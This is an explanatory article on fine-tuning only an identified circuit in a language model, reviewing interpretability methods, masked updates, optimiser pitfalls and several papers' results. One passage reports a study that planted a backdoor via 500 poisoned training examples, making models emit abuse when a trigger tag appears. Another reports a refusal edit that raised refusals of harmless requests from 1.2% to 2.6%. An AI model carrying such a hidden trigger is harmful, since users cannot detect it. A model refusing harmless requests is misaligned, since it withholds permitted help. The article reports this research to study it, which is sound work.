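# Fine-tuning only an identified circuit: does it make changes to a language model controllable and explainable?

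## What does it mean to fine-tune only a circuit, and what is it supposed to achieve?

Circuit-restricted fine-tuning changes only a small, chosen part of a trained language model. Researchers first look for the circuit behind a task, meaning a small set of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that is enough to produce the behaviour. They then train the model on new examples while holding every weight outside the circuit fixed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study critical of the approach, describes the same two steps, locating and updating. Ordinary training changes nearly all of a large model's billions of weights, and nobody can interpret the result. A change confined to a known part of the model ought to be easier to control and explain.

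Whether it is easier depends on what researchers know about the place. Explaining this requires some background from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers.

### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, and layer after layer adds to that list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

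$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws on, or "attends to", and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each with one set of weights that responds to a pattern in the stream and another that determines what the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

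Every unit only adds to the stream, so the final list of numbers is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each unit added. From here on, "component" means any unit a researcher can change or switch off on its own, such as a head, a neuron or a weight matrix.

The components form a graph, with an edge from each component that writes to the stream to each later component that reads from it. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041 such edges in GPT-2 and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, treating each head and each layer's MLP as a separate component. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough to produce one behaviour.

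### An example: who got the drink?

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

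One can find the answer by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do something similar. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where. *Induction heads*, which depend on *previous token heads*, supply the same signal by another route. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) use the signal to make the *name mover heads* attend less to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output.

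The two remaining classes are odder. *Negative name mover heads* make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why. The eight *backup name mover heads* take over the copying when the regular name movers are switched off.

Separate tests support many of these names as descriptions of what the heads do. If a name mover copies names, feeding it any name should raise that name's logit. Wang and colleagues simulated this and found the input name among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

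### How researchers find a circuit and test it

The basic tool is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and seeing what the model can no longer do. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value being there. They instead used the component's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which but keeps the information that there is a name at that position.

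Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that has the same form but a different right answer. She then inserts one component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the clean answer's score drops, that component carried information the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which makes the swap only along chosen connections. They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that fed the ones they had already found.

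To test a candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything else and measure how well the model still performs, which they call faithfulness. For the 26-head circuit, the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

That is a good score, but it doesn't mean the account is complete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads filled in. A deliberate search for awkward cases turned up sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The investigation also left the MLPs aside, although the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are off. So the field's showpiece is a partial explanation, and its discoverers present it as one. (Whether a behaviour has a single circuit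 at all is a further question, with a section of its own below.)

Patching tens of thousands of edges one at a time, over many prompts, is slow, so most work on circuit-restricted training uses faster estimates. A common one is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used in *C-ΔΘ* to find the components behind a model's refusals.

1. They run the model twice on the same harmful request, once followed by the opening of a refusal (the clean run) and once by the opening of a compliant answer (the corrupted run).
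2. They choose a number that says how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the clean run. Theirs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.
3. Instead of swapping activations one by one, they compute gradients, which give the rate at which that number changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every component. Multiplying it by the difference between corrupted and clean activations estimates what the full swap would do.
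4. They take gradients at several points on the way from clean to corrupted and average them. This is the "integrated" part.
5. They average the size of the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the components and keep the top fraction.

Step 4 averages gradients along the path because a gradient describes only small changes, and the gradient at the clean run alone can't rank the components. At the clean run, the divergence compares a distribution with itself, so it is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero for every component, including the important ones. Further along the path, the gradients differ between components, which makes the ranking informative.

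The edges are still ranked by estimated scores, so researchers have to test separately whether the top-ranked edges form a faithful circuit. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, keep the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model they compare and warn that these may not form a complete or even a minimally faithful circuit.

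### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves its user not knowing

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples that pair an input with the desired output. For each batch, a program computes the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired outputs a low probability, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Together, these adjustments change each weight matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$.

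The user then knows that the loss went down. She can also subtract the old model's weights from the new model's to see how each one changed, but she has no way to tell from those changes how the model will behave.

Fine-tuning can improve a model on the task it is trained for while making it much worse at others. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to judge the sentiment of texts in four local languages of Indonesia. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, raised average accuracy on this task from 49.8% to 55.3%. But accuracy on a related task, recognising emotions in Indonesian, fell from 41.3% to 6.1%.

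The damage can also be deliberate. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) built models with a backdoor by putting 500 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,500. The models repeated a line of abuse when a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Otherwise they followed instructions as usual, so a user who didn't know the tag would have had little reason to suspect anything.

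The most common economical method doesn't solve this. LoRA, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $r$, the rank, is small and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But the product $BA$ generally has few zero entries, so the update changes nearly every weight in the matrix. Different pairs of thin matrices can also produce the same update. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the pair $BQ^{-1}$ and $QA$ gives exactly the same update as $B$ and $A$, so an analyst who interprets one row of $A$ is reading meaning into an accident of the training run. Masiak and colleagues make this point and write that confining an update to an adapter "does not enforce interpretability".

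### The masked update

Circuit-restricted fine-tuning adds one ingredient to the ordinary update:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W$$

$W_{\text{base}}$ is a weight matrix before training, and $W_{\text{new}}$ is the same matrix afterwards. $\Delta W$ is the change computed in training, before masking. The mask $M$ is a matrix of the same shape, with a one for each weight in the circuit and a zero for every other weight. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, suppose four weights are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the computed changes are 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, and the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1. Only the first and fourth weights change, so the new weights are 0.6, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.85.

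Fine-tuning only a circuit restricts which weights can change during training, rather than training the whole model and undoing most of the changes at the end. Kasliwal and colleagues, for instance, set the gradient to zero outside the mask at every training step. The free weights therefore adapt to the fixed weights around them, and they usually reach different values than they would have in unrestricted training.

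Turning a circuit into a mask is mostly a matter of looking up which weights belong to each component. A head occupies a fixed slice of four matrices, and a neuron occupies a row of one matrix and a column of another. In GPT-2 small, a head has about 197,000 weights, so a mask for the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit would make about 5.1 million weights trainable, or about 4% of the model.

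A mask over the model's weights can't capture the circuit's edges, though. A connection through the residual stream is an addition with no weights of its own, so the mask can mark only the components at its two ends. If training changes how a head reads the stream, it changes how the head reads everything in the stream, including what comes from outside the circuit.

A circuit is also defined by token position. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, since each head matters only at certain places in the sentence. But a head uses the same weights at every position and in every text, so the mask has to free 26 of the model's 144 heads (18%) to change, and those changes apply everywhere. Some of these are induction heads, which were already known to continue repeated patterns, and Wang and colleagues were surprised to find them serving a different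 function here. Training them for this task could therefore also change how the model continues repeated patterns.

### Confinement, control and explanation

Suppose someone wants GPT-2 small to give the repeated name, "John", where it now gives "Mary", and trains only those 26 heads until it does. She might then make three claims. *Confinement* is the claim that only these weights changed, *control* that only the intended behaviour changed, and *explanation* that she can say what the model has learned and predict its effects. Papers in this area often conflate these claims, which need quite different evidence.

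Confinement holds by construction, and anyone with both versions of the model can confirm it by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Some training programs also shrink all weights a little at each step, so the mask has to stop that too. Kasliwal and colleagues use the phrase "by construction" for their update. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to improve mathematical reasoning by applying gradients "exclusively" to the components they have selected. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to repair recurring mistakes by merging their trained changes into the chosen rows of the weight matrices, "leaving all other parameters unchanged".

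The update can extend beyond the circuit. Nur'aini and colleagues, for example, train the heads of their circuit and also LayerNorm, the rescaling steps throughout the network. The small percentages that these papers report also measure different things. The 1.59% in Prakash and colleagues is a share of heads and neurons, the 1.40% in Liu and colleagues is a share of the rows in the MLP matrices, and the 2.4% in Nur'aini and colleagues is a share of parameters.

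Freezing the rest of the weights doesn't guarantee control over the model's behaviour, because every changed head writes into the residual stream, which all later components read. A small edit can therefore change what the model does on almost any input. In the invented example, the model presumably also uses the name-copying heads on other texts, and we don't know how fine-tuning has affected its behaviour there until we test it.

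The papers claim that their edits are controlled. Prakash and colleagues promise "minimal impact on other abilities". Liu and colleagues call their repair surgical and describe it as "largely preserving other capabilities". Kasliwal and colleagues write that their edit "limits collateral changes outside the localized mechanism". All three groups report scores on tasks that the training wasn't meant to affect. Kasliwal and colleagues also count refusals of harmless requests, a likely side effect of a refusal edit. In one of their edited models, the rate of these refusals rose from 1.2% to 2.6%.

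Good scores of this kind may have nothing to do with the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, reports an experiment that trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 500 yes-or-no questions. The trainable weights were chosen by a circuit method, chosen at random in equal number, or not restricted at all. The experiment then measured perplexity on ordinary text, which rises as a model predicts text worse. The original model scored 11.05. Perplexity rose to between 14.2 and 22.0 with unrestricted training, 12.0 and 14.1 with circuit-selected weights, and 11.7 and 13.9 with randomly selected weights. Restricting the update helped, but selecting weights by circuit worked no better than selecting them at random. The experiment covered only one model, one task and one random seed, so it doesn't establish a general result. But it does mean that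 a claim of control through *circuits* needs a random-subset control, in which the same training is applied to an equal number of randomly chosen components.

Explaining the update is the most demanding goal. In the invented case, the model now outputs "John". It may have learned to give the name that appears twice or the name that appears last. These are the same name in every training sentence, so the training data can't distinguish the two rules, and both could presumably be implemented in the same 26 heads. If John runs into Tom before handing over the drink, the first rule gives "John" and the second gives "Tom". Someone who can explain the update can predict which name the model will output before running it. The mask doesn't help with this prediction because it is the same under both rules.

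Wang and colleagues at least partly met a standard like this for a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. By their account, the model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so it should make more mistakes if the text also mentions Mary twice. When they added a sentence with a second mention of Mary, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a third mention of John instead, the figure fell to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, given enough effort, but they were able to use it to predict the model's errors correctly.

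The recent training papers mostly use the vocabulary of explanation without attempting that kind of test on the update. Kasliwal and colleagues ask whether a "mechanistic understanding" of refusal can become a weight change, but they show only that the relevant components are concentrated in the early and final layers and sparse between them, not what those components compute. Liu and colleagues speak of "error circuits" and show that suppressing these units corrects many wrong answers, even when they rephrase the questions. This ties the units to the mistakes and makes it less likely that the link depends on particular wording, but it doesn't identify the faulty computation. Nur'aini and colleagues credit their method with the "most balanced and interpretable profile" among those they tried, but acknowledge in their limitations section that the circuits are "not exhaustive explanations of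 model behavior".

Masiak and colleagues use the boldest wording, saying they want a method that "makes the fine-tuning update itself auditable". They train a specially structured adapter and then look for circuits inside it, rather than restricting training to an existing circuit, so their search is at least directed at what the model has just learned. Circuit-restricted fine-tuning identifies the circuit before training, so it describes the old model, and training then changes exactly the components described.

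## How is a fine-tuning update confined to a circuit?

Researchers find circuits in quite different ways, but the procedure for training only a circuit is much the same everywhere:

1. Collect examples that show the behaviour, ideally paired with near-identical examples that don't.
2. Score each component by how much it contributes to the behaviour.
3. Choose a cut-off and keep the components above it.
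4. Look up the weights that belong to those components and build the mask from them.
5. Train on the desired outputs, multiplying every gradient by the mask so that weights outside the circuit get a gradient of zero.
6. Compare the frozen weights with their original values to confirm that they haven't moved.

The first three steps leave researchers a lot of choice about what ends up in the circuit. The last step can fail. In at least one training run, weights that were supposed to be frozen changed, and the model's score on a standard test fell almost to chance.

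### Choosing examples and scoring components

The scores reflect any difference between the examples, so the choice of examples matters. Ordinary text rarely contains pairs like the sentences about Mary and John, where a researcher can change only the names. Nur'aini and colleagues, who work with natural sentences, instead compare each head's output with its average over a set with equal numbers of examples from each class. They then score the head by how strongly the difference favours the correct label over the others.

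Liu and colleagues want to repair a model's mistakes, so they look for the components behind its wrong answers. They run the model on a set of questions and sort its answers into right and wrong. Another language model then corrects each wrong answer, changing as little as possible. The originally correct answers form a second set, which helps the search avoid units the model needs to answer correctly.

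They also score the units together rather than one by one. They multiply each unit's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and learn all these numbers at once by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. They want each unit to end up either on or off, but a circuit that works with units at 0.4 may not work once the numbers are rounded. So they round during the forward pass but compute the gradient as if they hadn't, a trick known as a straight-through estimator.

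A second stage addresses errors that a model can make when writing its own answers and that a corrected text doesn't reveal. The masked model writes several answers to each question, and a reinforcement-learning update shifts the mask towards the settings that produced better ones. Finally, Liu and colleagues switch units back on in groups, starting with those that the search had closed least firmly, and leave each group on if accuracy holds up.

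A "circuit" usually means a set of components that is enough to perform a task, but Liu and colleagues define theirs as a set of units whose suppression corrects errors. The components that work out the right answer are therefore mostly elsewhere. The circuit may still be a good place to train, but finding it doesn't explain how the model solves the problem.

The size of a published circuit also depends partly on a cut-off that researchers choose. Kasliwal and colleagues keep a fixed top fraction of components, and Liu and colleagues cap the number of units that the search may close in each matrix. Other methods penalize each selected component and adjust the strength of the penalty. A tighter cut-off freezes more of the model but leaves fewer weights for learning the new behaviour.

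### Heads, neurons or whole matrices

It is easiest to freeze or train whole matrices, because training software can simply leave a matrix out. But one matrix usually holds the query weights of every head in a layer, so a researcher who wants to train one head would free all its neighbours too. *From Parameters to Data*, a 2026 paper on training only task-sensitive heads, instead masks the gradient head by head:

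$$\nabla_{\theta^h}\mathcal{L} \leftarrow m_h \cdot \nabla_{\theta^h}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta^h$ stands for the weights of head $h$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $m_h$ is 1 for a selected head and 0 for any other.

In many recent models, each neuron has weights in three matrices. The "up" and "gate" matrices together determine how active the neuron is, and the "down" matrix determines what it writes to the residual stream. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tries to make a Gemma model less sycophantic by unfreezing each selected neuron's weights in all three matrices.

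Liu and colleagues select rows of the three matrices independently. A row of the gate or up matrix belongs to a single neuron, but a row of the down matrix combines the outputs of all the neurons in the layer into one number of the residual stream. Training that row can therefore change how every neuron in the layer affects that number.

The same update can look large or small depending on what is counted. Nur'aini and colleagues train 2.4% of the parameters in their smaller Llama model, but this includes 12% of its attention heads (62.8 of 512 on average), because most of the weights are in the MLPs and embeddings. Liu and colleagues count matrix rows, which differ in length. In Llama-3.1-8B, a row of the down matrix has 14,336 weights, while a row of the gate or up matrix has 4,096.

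### Why frozen weights can move

A gradient of zero doesn't guarantee that a weight stays put. The usual optimiser for language models, AdamW, changes each weight in two ways at every step. One change follows the gradient. The other, weight decay, shrinks the weight slightly towards zero, to discourage needlessly large values. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* gives the second change as

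$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\lambda\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the weight, $\gamma$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, 0.01 by default. The gradient doesn't appear in this formula, so masking it has no effect on the decay. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, each step removes one millionth of the weight, and 8,000 steps remove about 0.8%. Stronger decay or a higher learning rate removes more.

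Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe what this did to an Nvidia model they were adapting to eight Indian languages. They had added 32,000 tokens to its vocabulary and wanted to train only the new tokens' rows in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors at the input and score them at the output. The old rows, which should have stayed fixed, drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps.

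In the faulty run, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, fell from 71.5% at the start of this training stage to 34.0%. Guessing would give 25%. Raj and colleagues now copy the old rows before every step, restore them afterwards, and check that they match bit for bit. Every prediction uses these rows, which makes them unusually sensitive to such a fault. The same drift in a few attention heads might do less harm, but the masking problem is the same there.

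The obvious remedy is to keep frozen weights away from the optimiser altogether. For part of a matrix, this isn't possible in the ordinary way. PyTorch optimisers skip a matrix that has no gradient, but they carry out the full step when the gradient exists and happens to be zero. A head is a slice of a larger matrix, so as soon as one head in it is trainable, the others have a gradient of zero instead of none. In a PyTorch forum thread, *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a user found that masked weights kept changing even after he had removed momentum, and stopped only when he also set weight decay to zero. (Momentum is a running average of past gradients. It can move a weight whose current gradient is zero if the weight had other gradients earlier, so the mask has to be in place from the first step.)

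*From Parameters to Data* describes masking the gradients as equivalent to applying the optimiser only to the selected heads. This is true for plain gradient descent, but not for an optimiser with weight decay, which changes weights even when their gradients are zero. *A Few Bad Neurons* combines a gradient mask with AdamW and weight decay, so the mask alone can't keep the unselected neurons' weights fixed.

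One can switch off weight decay, restore the frozen values after each step as Raj and colleagues do, or avoid masking the original weights at all. Liu and colleagues avoid masking by freezing the whole original model and training separate changes, which start at zero and which they later merge into the selected rows. Any weight decay then shrinks these changes, which keeps the model closer to the original.

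Even if the frozen weights do not change at all, training still affects the frozen components through the residual stream. In a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, a researcher can cut the connections from trainable units to frozen ones. The shared residual stream rules this out in transformers, so *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) proposes choosing which weights to freeze by estimating how much an update to each would disturb the rest.

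### Constructive Circuit Amplification: finding the decisive token

Prakash and colleagues also ran their method without the mask, so we can see what the circuit contributed.

They wanted to make models better at solving mathematical word problems, and used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of 100 problem templates with 50 versions each. They split each template's versions into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. Because the test problems are new versions of templates that the models may have seen in training, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does better on new kinds of problem.

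Prakash and colleagues looked through the models' wrong solutions and found more faulty reasoning than bad arithmetic. They suspected that the models already had components that favoured the right steps, but that these competed with others that introduced noise. If so, strengthening the helpful components should be enough.

Earlier circuit studies mostly looked at tasks with single-token answers, so it was clear where to measure. A worked solution has many tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether the answer is right, so the first step is to find the one that does.

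The researchers first have the model solve each training problem by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They then sample less probable tokens until the model produces a solution with the opposite outcome (a wrong one if the greedy solution was right, or vice versa). They drop problems for which the model never produces one.

The simple way to compare the two solutions, called the *prefix* method, is to take the first token at which they differ. In the paper's example, about a school year of 67 pupils, 38 of them girls, the first difference is a comma in one solution and a full stop in the other. But if the model is given the wrong solution up to and including the full stop, and continues greedily, it still gets the right answer, so the full stop wasn't the mistake.

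The *branching* method tests each token in this way. Suppose the greedy solution is right and the sampled one, with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, is wrong. The researchers give the model the first token of the wrong solution and let it finish greedily, then the first two tokens, then the first three, and so on. The pivotal token $y_k$ is the first one that turns the outcome from right to wrong:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}) \text{ is correct}, \qquad f(y_1,\dots,y_k) \text{ is incorrect}$$

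where $f$ is the final answer that greedy decoding reaches from that beginning. When the greedy solution is the wrong one, they look for the first token of the sampled solution that turns the outcome from wrong to right.

In the school example, the model has calculated that there are 29 boys, mentioned that 6 girls were absent, and just written "but". It goes on to the right answer if the next word is "the", but not if it is "no". The training example consists of the text up to and including "but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no".

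For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, this gave 512 examples. Finding them takes a lot of compute because each candidate token needs its own completed solution.

### Learning a mask by doubling outputs

Next, Prakash and colleagues look for components that favour the desired token. They give each component a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and change its output $h$ as follows:

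$$h_{\text{new}} = m \cdot 2h + (1-m)\cdot h = (1+m)\,h$$

Each MLP neuron has its own mask value $m$, as does each query, key and value part of an attention head. The component's output is unchanged when $m = 0$ and doubles when $m = 1$. Doubling the output of a value part makes the head copy twice as strongly. Doubling that of a query or key part doubles the attention scores in the standard formula, which concentrates attention on the positions the head already favoured.

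The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left(\text{logit}_{\text{desired}} - \text{logit}_{\text{undesired}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term falls as the desired token becomes more likely relative to the undesired one. The second adds a penalty for every component in the mask, so a component stays in only if doubling it lowers the first term by more than the penalty. Prakash and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 and trained each mask for up to 50 passes through the data.

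This method finds components that help with the task when strengthened. It doesn't test whether they could do the task with everything else ablated, so they may not form a faithful circuit.

Nor is it as small as it sounds. For Gemma-2-9B, Prakash and colleagues report a mask of 0.17% of components. Neurons make up 99.8% of the components they count, so a mask could contain every head in the model and still come to only about 0.2%. On average, the mask for this model contained 337 query heads, 194 key heads, 135 value heads and 649 neurons. (These averages add up to 0.22%, a little more than the reported figure.)

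Gemma-2-9B has 672 query heads, 336 key heads and 336 value heads, so the mask frees half of the query heads and more than half of the key heads. Multiplying the number of freed components of each type by their size gives about 620 million weights, nearly 7% of the model. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the mask includes 180 of 208 query heads. The penalty may be partly responsible for these large shares, because it is the same for a head as for a neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, a head has over 900,000 weights in its query part alone, while a neuron has about 11,000.

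### Fifty gradient steps

In the last stage, Prakash and colleagues remove the doubling and fine-tune the selected components for 50 steps, with the negative logit difference as the loss. Each step uses all the examples. They check accuracy on the validation problems every two steps up to the tenth and every ten steps after that, and keep the best version of the model.

The choice of version matters because the loss has no minimum. Training would keep widening the gap between the two logits long after the model had learned to prefer the right token. Validation accuracy and the learning rate effectively determine how much the update changes the model.

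They compared the result with two other ways of fine-tuning each model. In the *unmasked* run, they skipped the search for components and trained all of them on the same examples. In the other, they used LoRA. The table shows accuracy on the 2,000 test problems after training on the examples from the branching method. The masked and unmasked figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Original | Masked (share of components) | Unmasked | LoRA |
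|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.807 | 0.881 (0.17%) | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.411 | 0.525 (1.59%) | 0.532 | 0.579 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.742 | 0.786 (0.44%) | 0.784 | 0.797 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.739 | 0.794 (0.25%) | 0.806 | 0.746 |

Fine-tuning with the mask improves all four models by between 4.4 and 11.4 percentage points, but fine-tuning without it improves them about as much. The average gain is 7.2 points with the mask and 7.5 without. The masked run is ahead on two models, by 0.6 and 0.2 points, and behind on the other two, by 0.7 and 1.2. None of these differences is larger than the spread between seeds.

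So finding the circuit wasn't necessary for the gain. The choice of training tokens seems to have mattered much more. When Prakash and colleagues used the first differing token instead of the pivotal one, with almost the same number of examples, the unmasked runs gained between 2.2 and 3.0 points less on every model. The masked runs also gained less. On Gemma-2-2B, the masked run's gain fell from 11.4 points to 2.9, while the unmasked run on the same examples still gained 9.1. Confining the update seems to have harmed learning in that case, perhaps because the mask had itself been learned from the wrong tokens.

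Some of the gain might come from any training on the models' own solutions rather than from the pivotal tokens, because Prakash and colleagues didn't train on randomly chosen positions, or on complete correct solutions with the same optimiser and number of steps. But whatever produced the gain was also present in the unmasked runs.

The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 11.4 points from changing "as little as 1.59%" of components, although 1.59% is the largest mask in the study. The results section cites a best gain of 12.1 points as evidence for sparse updates, but that figure comes from an unmasked run.

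### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA does better than the masked update on Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-13B and worse on the other two models. The masked update's wins on those other two are weak evidence for the circuit, because the two methods were trained differently. LoRA made two passes over the original training problems, while the circuit method made 50 passes over pairs of desired and undesired tokens.

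Prakash and colleagues explain that the token pairs are part of their method, so giving them to LoRA would make the comparison less clear, and that the set is far too small for LoRA. It has 61% to 80% as many examples as LoRA's set, though each example concerns only one choice of token. Withholding the pairs from LoRA makes sense for comparing two complete methods, but it leaves too many differences between them to tell whether restricting the weights helps. The unmasked run also beats LoRA on both models where the masked run does, so the mask can't explain the advantage there.

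LoRA may also have been a weak baseline in those two cases. On both Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, five of the eight learning rates that Prakash and colleagues tried for LoRA left the model worse at the task than before training. The table above gives LoRA's best result.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of units does matter. Their repair raised Qwen3-8B from 80% to 91% on GSM8K, the set of school problems from which GSM-Symbolic derives. Training the circuit from the first stage of their search, before the reinforcement learning and pruning, raised it only to 87%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair reached 77%, while training the first-stage circuit gave 73%, no better than the original model. However, because the first-stage circuit was not pruned, it may differ from the final one in size as well as location.

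LoRA reached 88% on Qwen3-8B but lowered Llama-3.1-8B to 50%, which again suggests that conclusions depend heavily on the comparison run. Liu and colleagues report no unmasked run like the one by Prakash and colleagues, and they ablated random circuits of matching size but did not train them.

### Side effects with and without the mask

A mask that adds nothing to the gain could still be useful if it protected the model's other abilities. Prakash and colleagues tested general knowledge in humanities and STEM subjects with MMLU, factual recall with TriviaQA, and resistance to common misconceptions with TruthfulQA. The table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, again with the branching examples.

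| Model | Training | MMLU humanities | MMLU STEM | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Masked | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| | Unmasked | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| | LoRA | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Masked | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| | Unmasked | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| | LoRA | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Masked | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
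| | Unmasked | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| | LoRA | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Masked | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| | Unmasked | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| | LoRA | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The masked models' scores changed little, as Prakash and colleagues had hoped, but so did the unmasked models' scores. In both cases, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.0. Fifty training steps on a few hundred choices of token apparently do little damage to these abilities, even when every component can change.

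The mask did best with the prefix examples, where Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA after unmasked training but only 0.4 after masked training. Its gains on the word problems were almost the same, 4.2 points unmasked and 4.1 masked, so the mask may have prevented some forgetting on that model without hurting performance on the task. But this is one large difference among 32 comparisons between masked and unmasked runs, and Prakash and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds for these tests.

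## Does confining the update leave other behaviour unchanged?

A mask prevents side effects that would have come from changing the weights it freezes. Side effects from changing the circuit remain, and they can grow because the circuit has to produce the whole change by itself. When Prakash and colleagues compared training with and without a mask, the reduction and the growth roughly balanced, so the side effects were much the same. A small calculation shows when to expect a different result.

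### When freezing weights helps and when it hurts

Suppose one number measures the behaviour a researcher wants to change, such as the difference between two logits, and another measures a behaviour she wants to leave alone. Each number has a gradient with one entry per weight. For a small update $\Delta$, the off-target effect is approximately

$$g_{\text{off}} \cdot \Delta = \sum_{i \in M} g_{\text{off},i}\,\Delta_i$$

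where $M$ is the set of weights that training may change. Frozen weights add nothing to the sum. If the off-target behaviour depends only on frozen weights, the whole sum is zero, which is the main reason to hope that masks work.

But the free weights don't change by the same amounts as they would without the mask. Many different updates would achieve a required target change $c$. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of squares, changes each free weight in proportion to its entry in the target gradient $g$:

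$$\Delta_i = \frac{c\,g_i}{\sum_{j \in M} g_j^2}$$

Freezing weights removes terms from the denominator, so the remaining weights have to change more.

For example, a model might have three weights, a target gradient of (3, 1, 1) and a required change of 1. The smallest update is (3, 1, 1)/11 if all three weights can change, and (1/3, 0, 0) if only the first can. The table shows the side effect of each update for three possible off-target gradients.

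| Off-target gradient | All weights free | Only the first weight free |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 3) | 0.55 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| (2, −3, −3) | 0 | 0.67 |

With the gradient (0, 3, 3), the off-target behaviour doesn't depend on the first weight, so confining the update to that weight removes the side effect. With the other two gradients, both behaviours depend on the first weight. For (2, 0, 0), confinement makes the side effect somewhat worse because the shared weight has to change more. For (2, −3, −3), changes to the other two weights had been cancelling the side effect, and freezing those weights removes the cancellation.

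A mask that confines the update to chosen components protects other behaviour only if those components contribute little to it. Most circuit searches don't check for this, since they rank components by their effect on the target behaviour.

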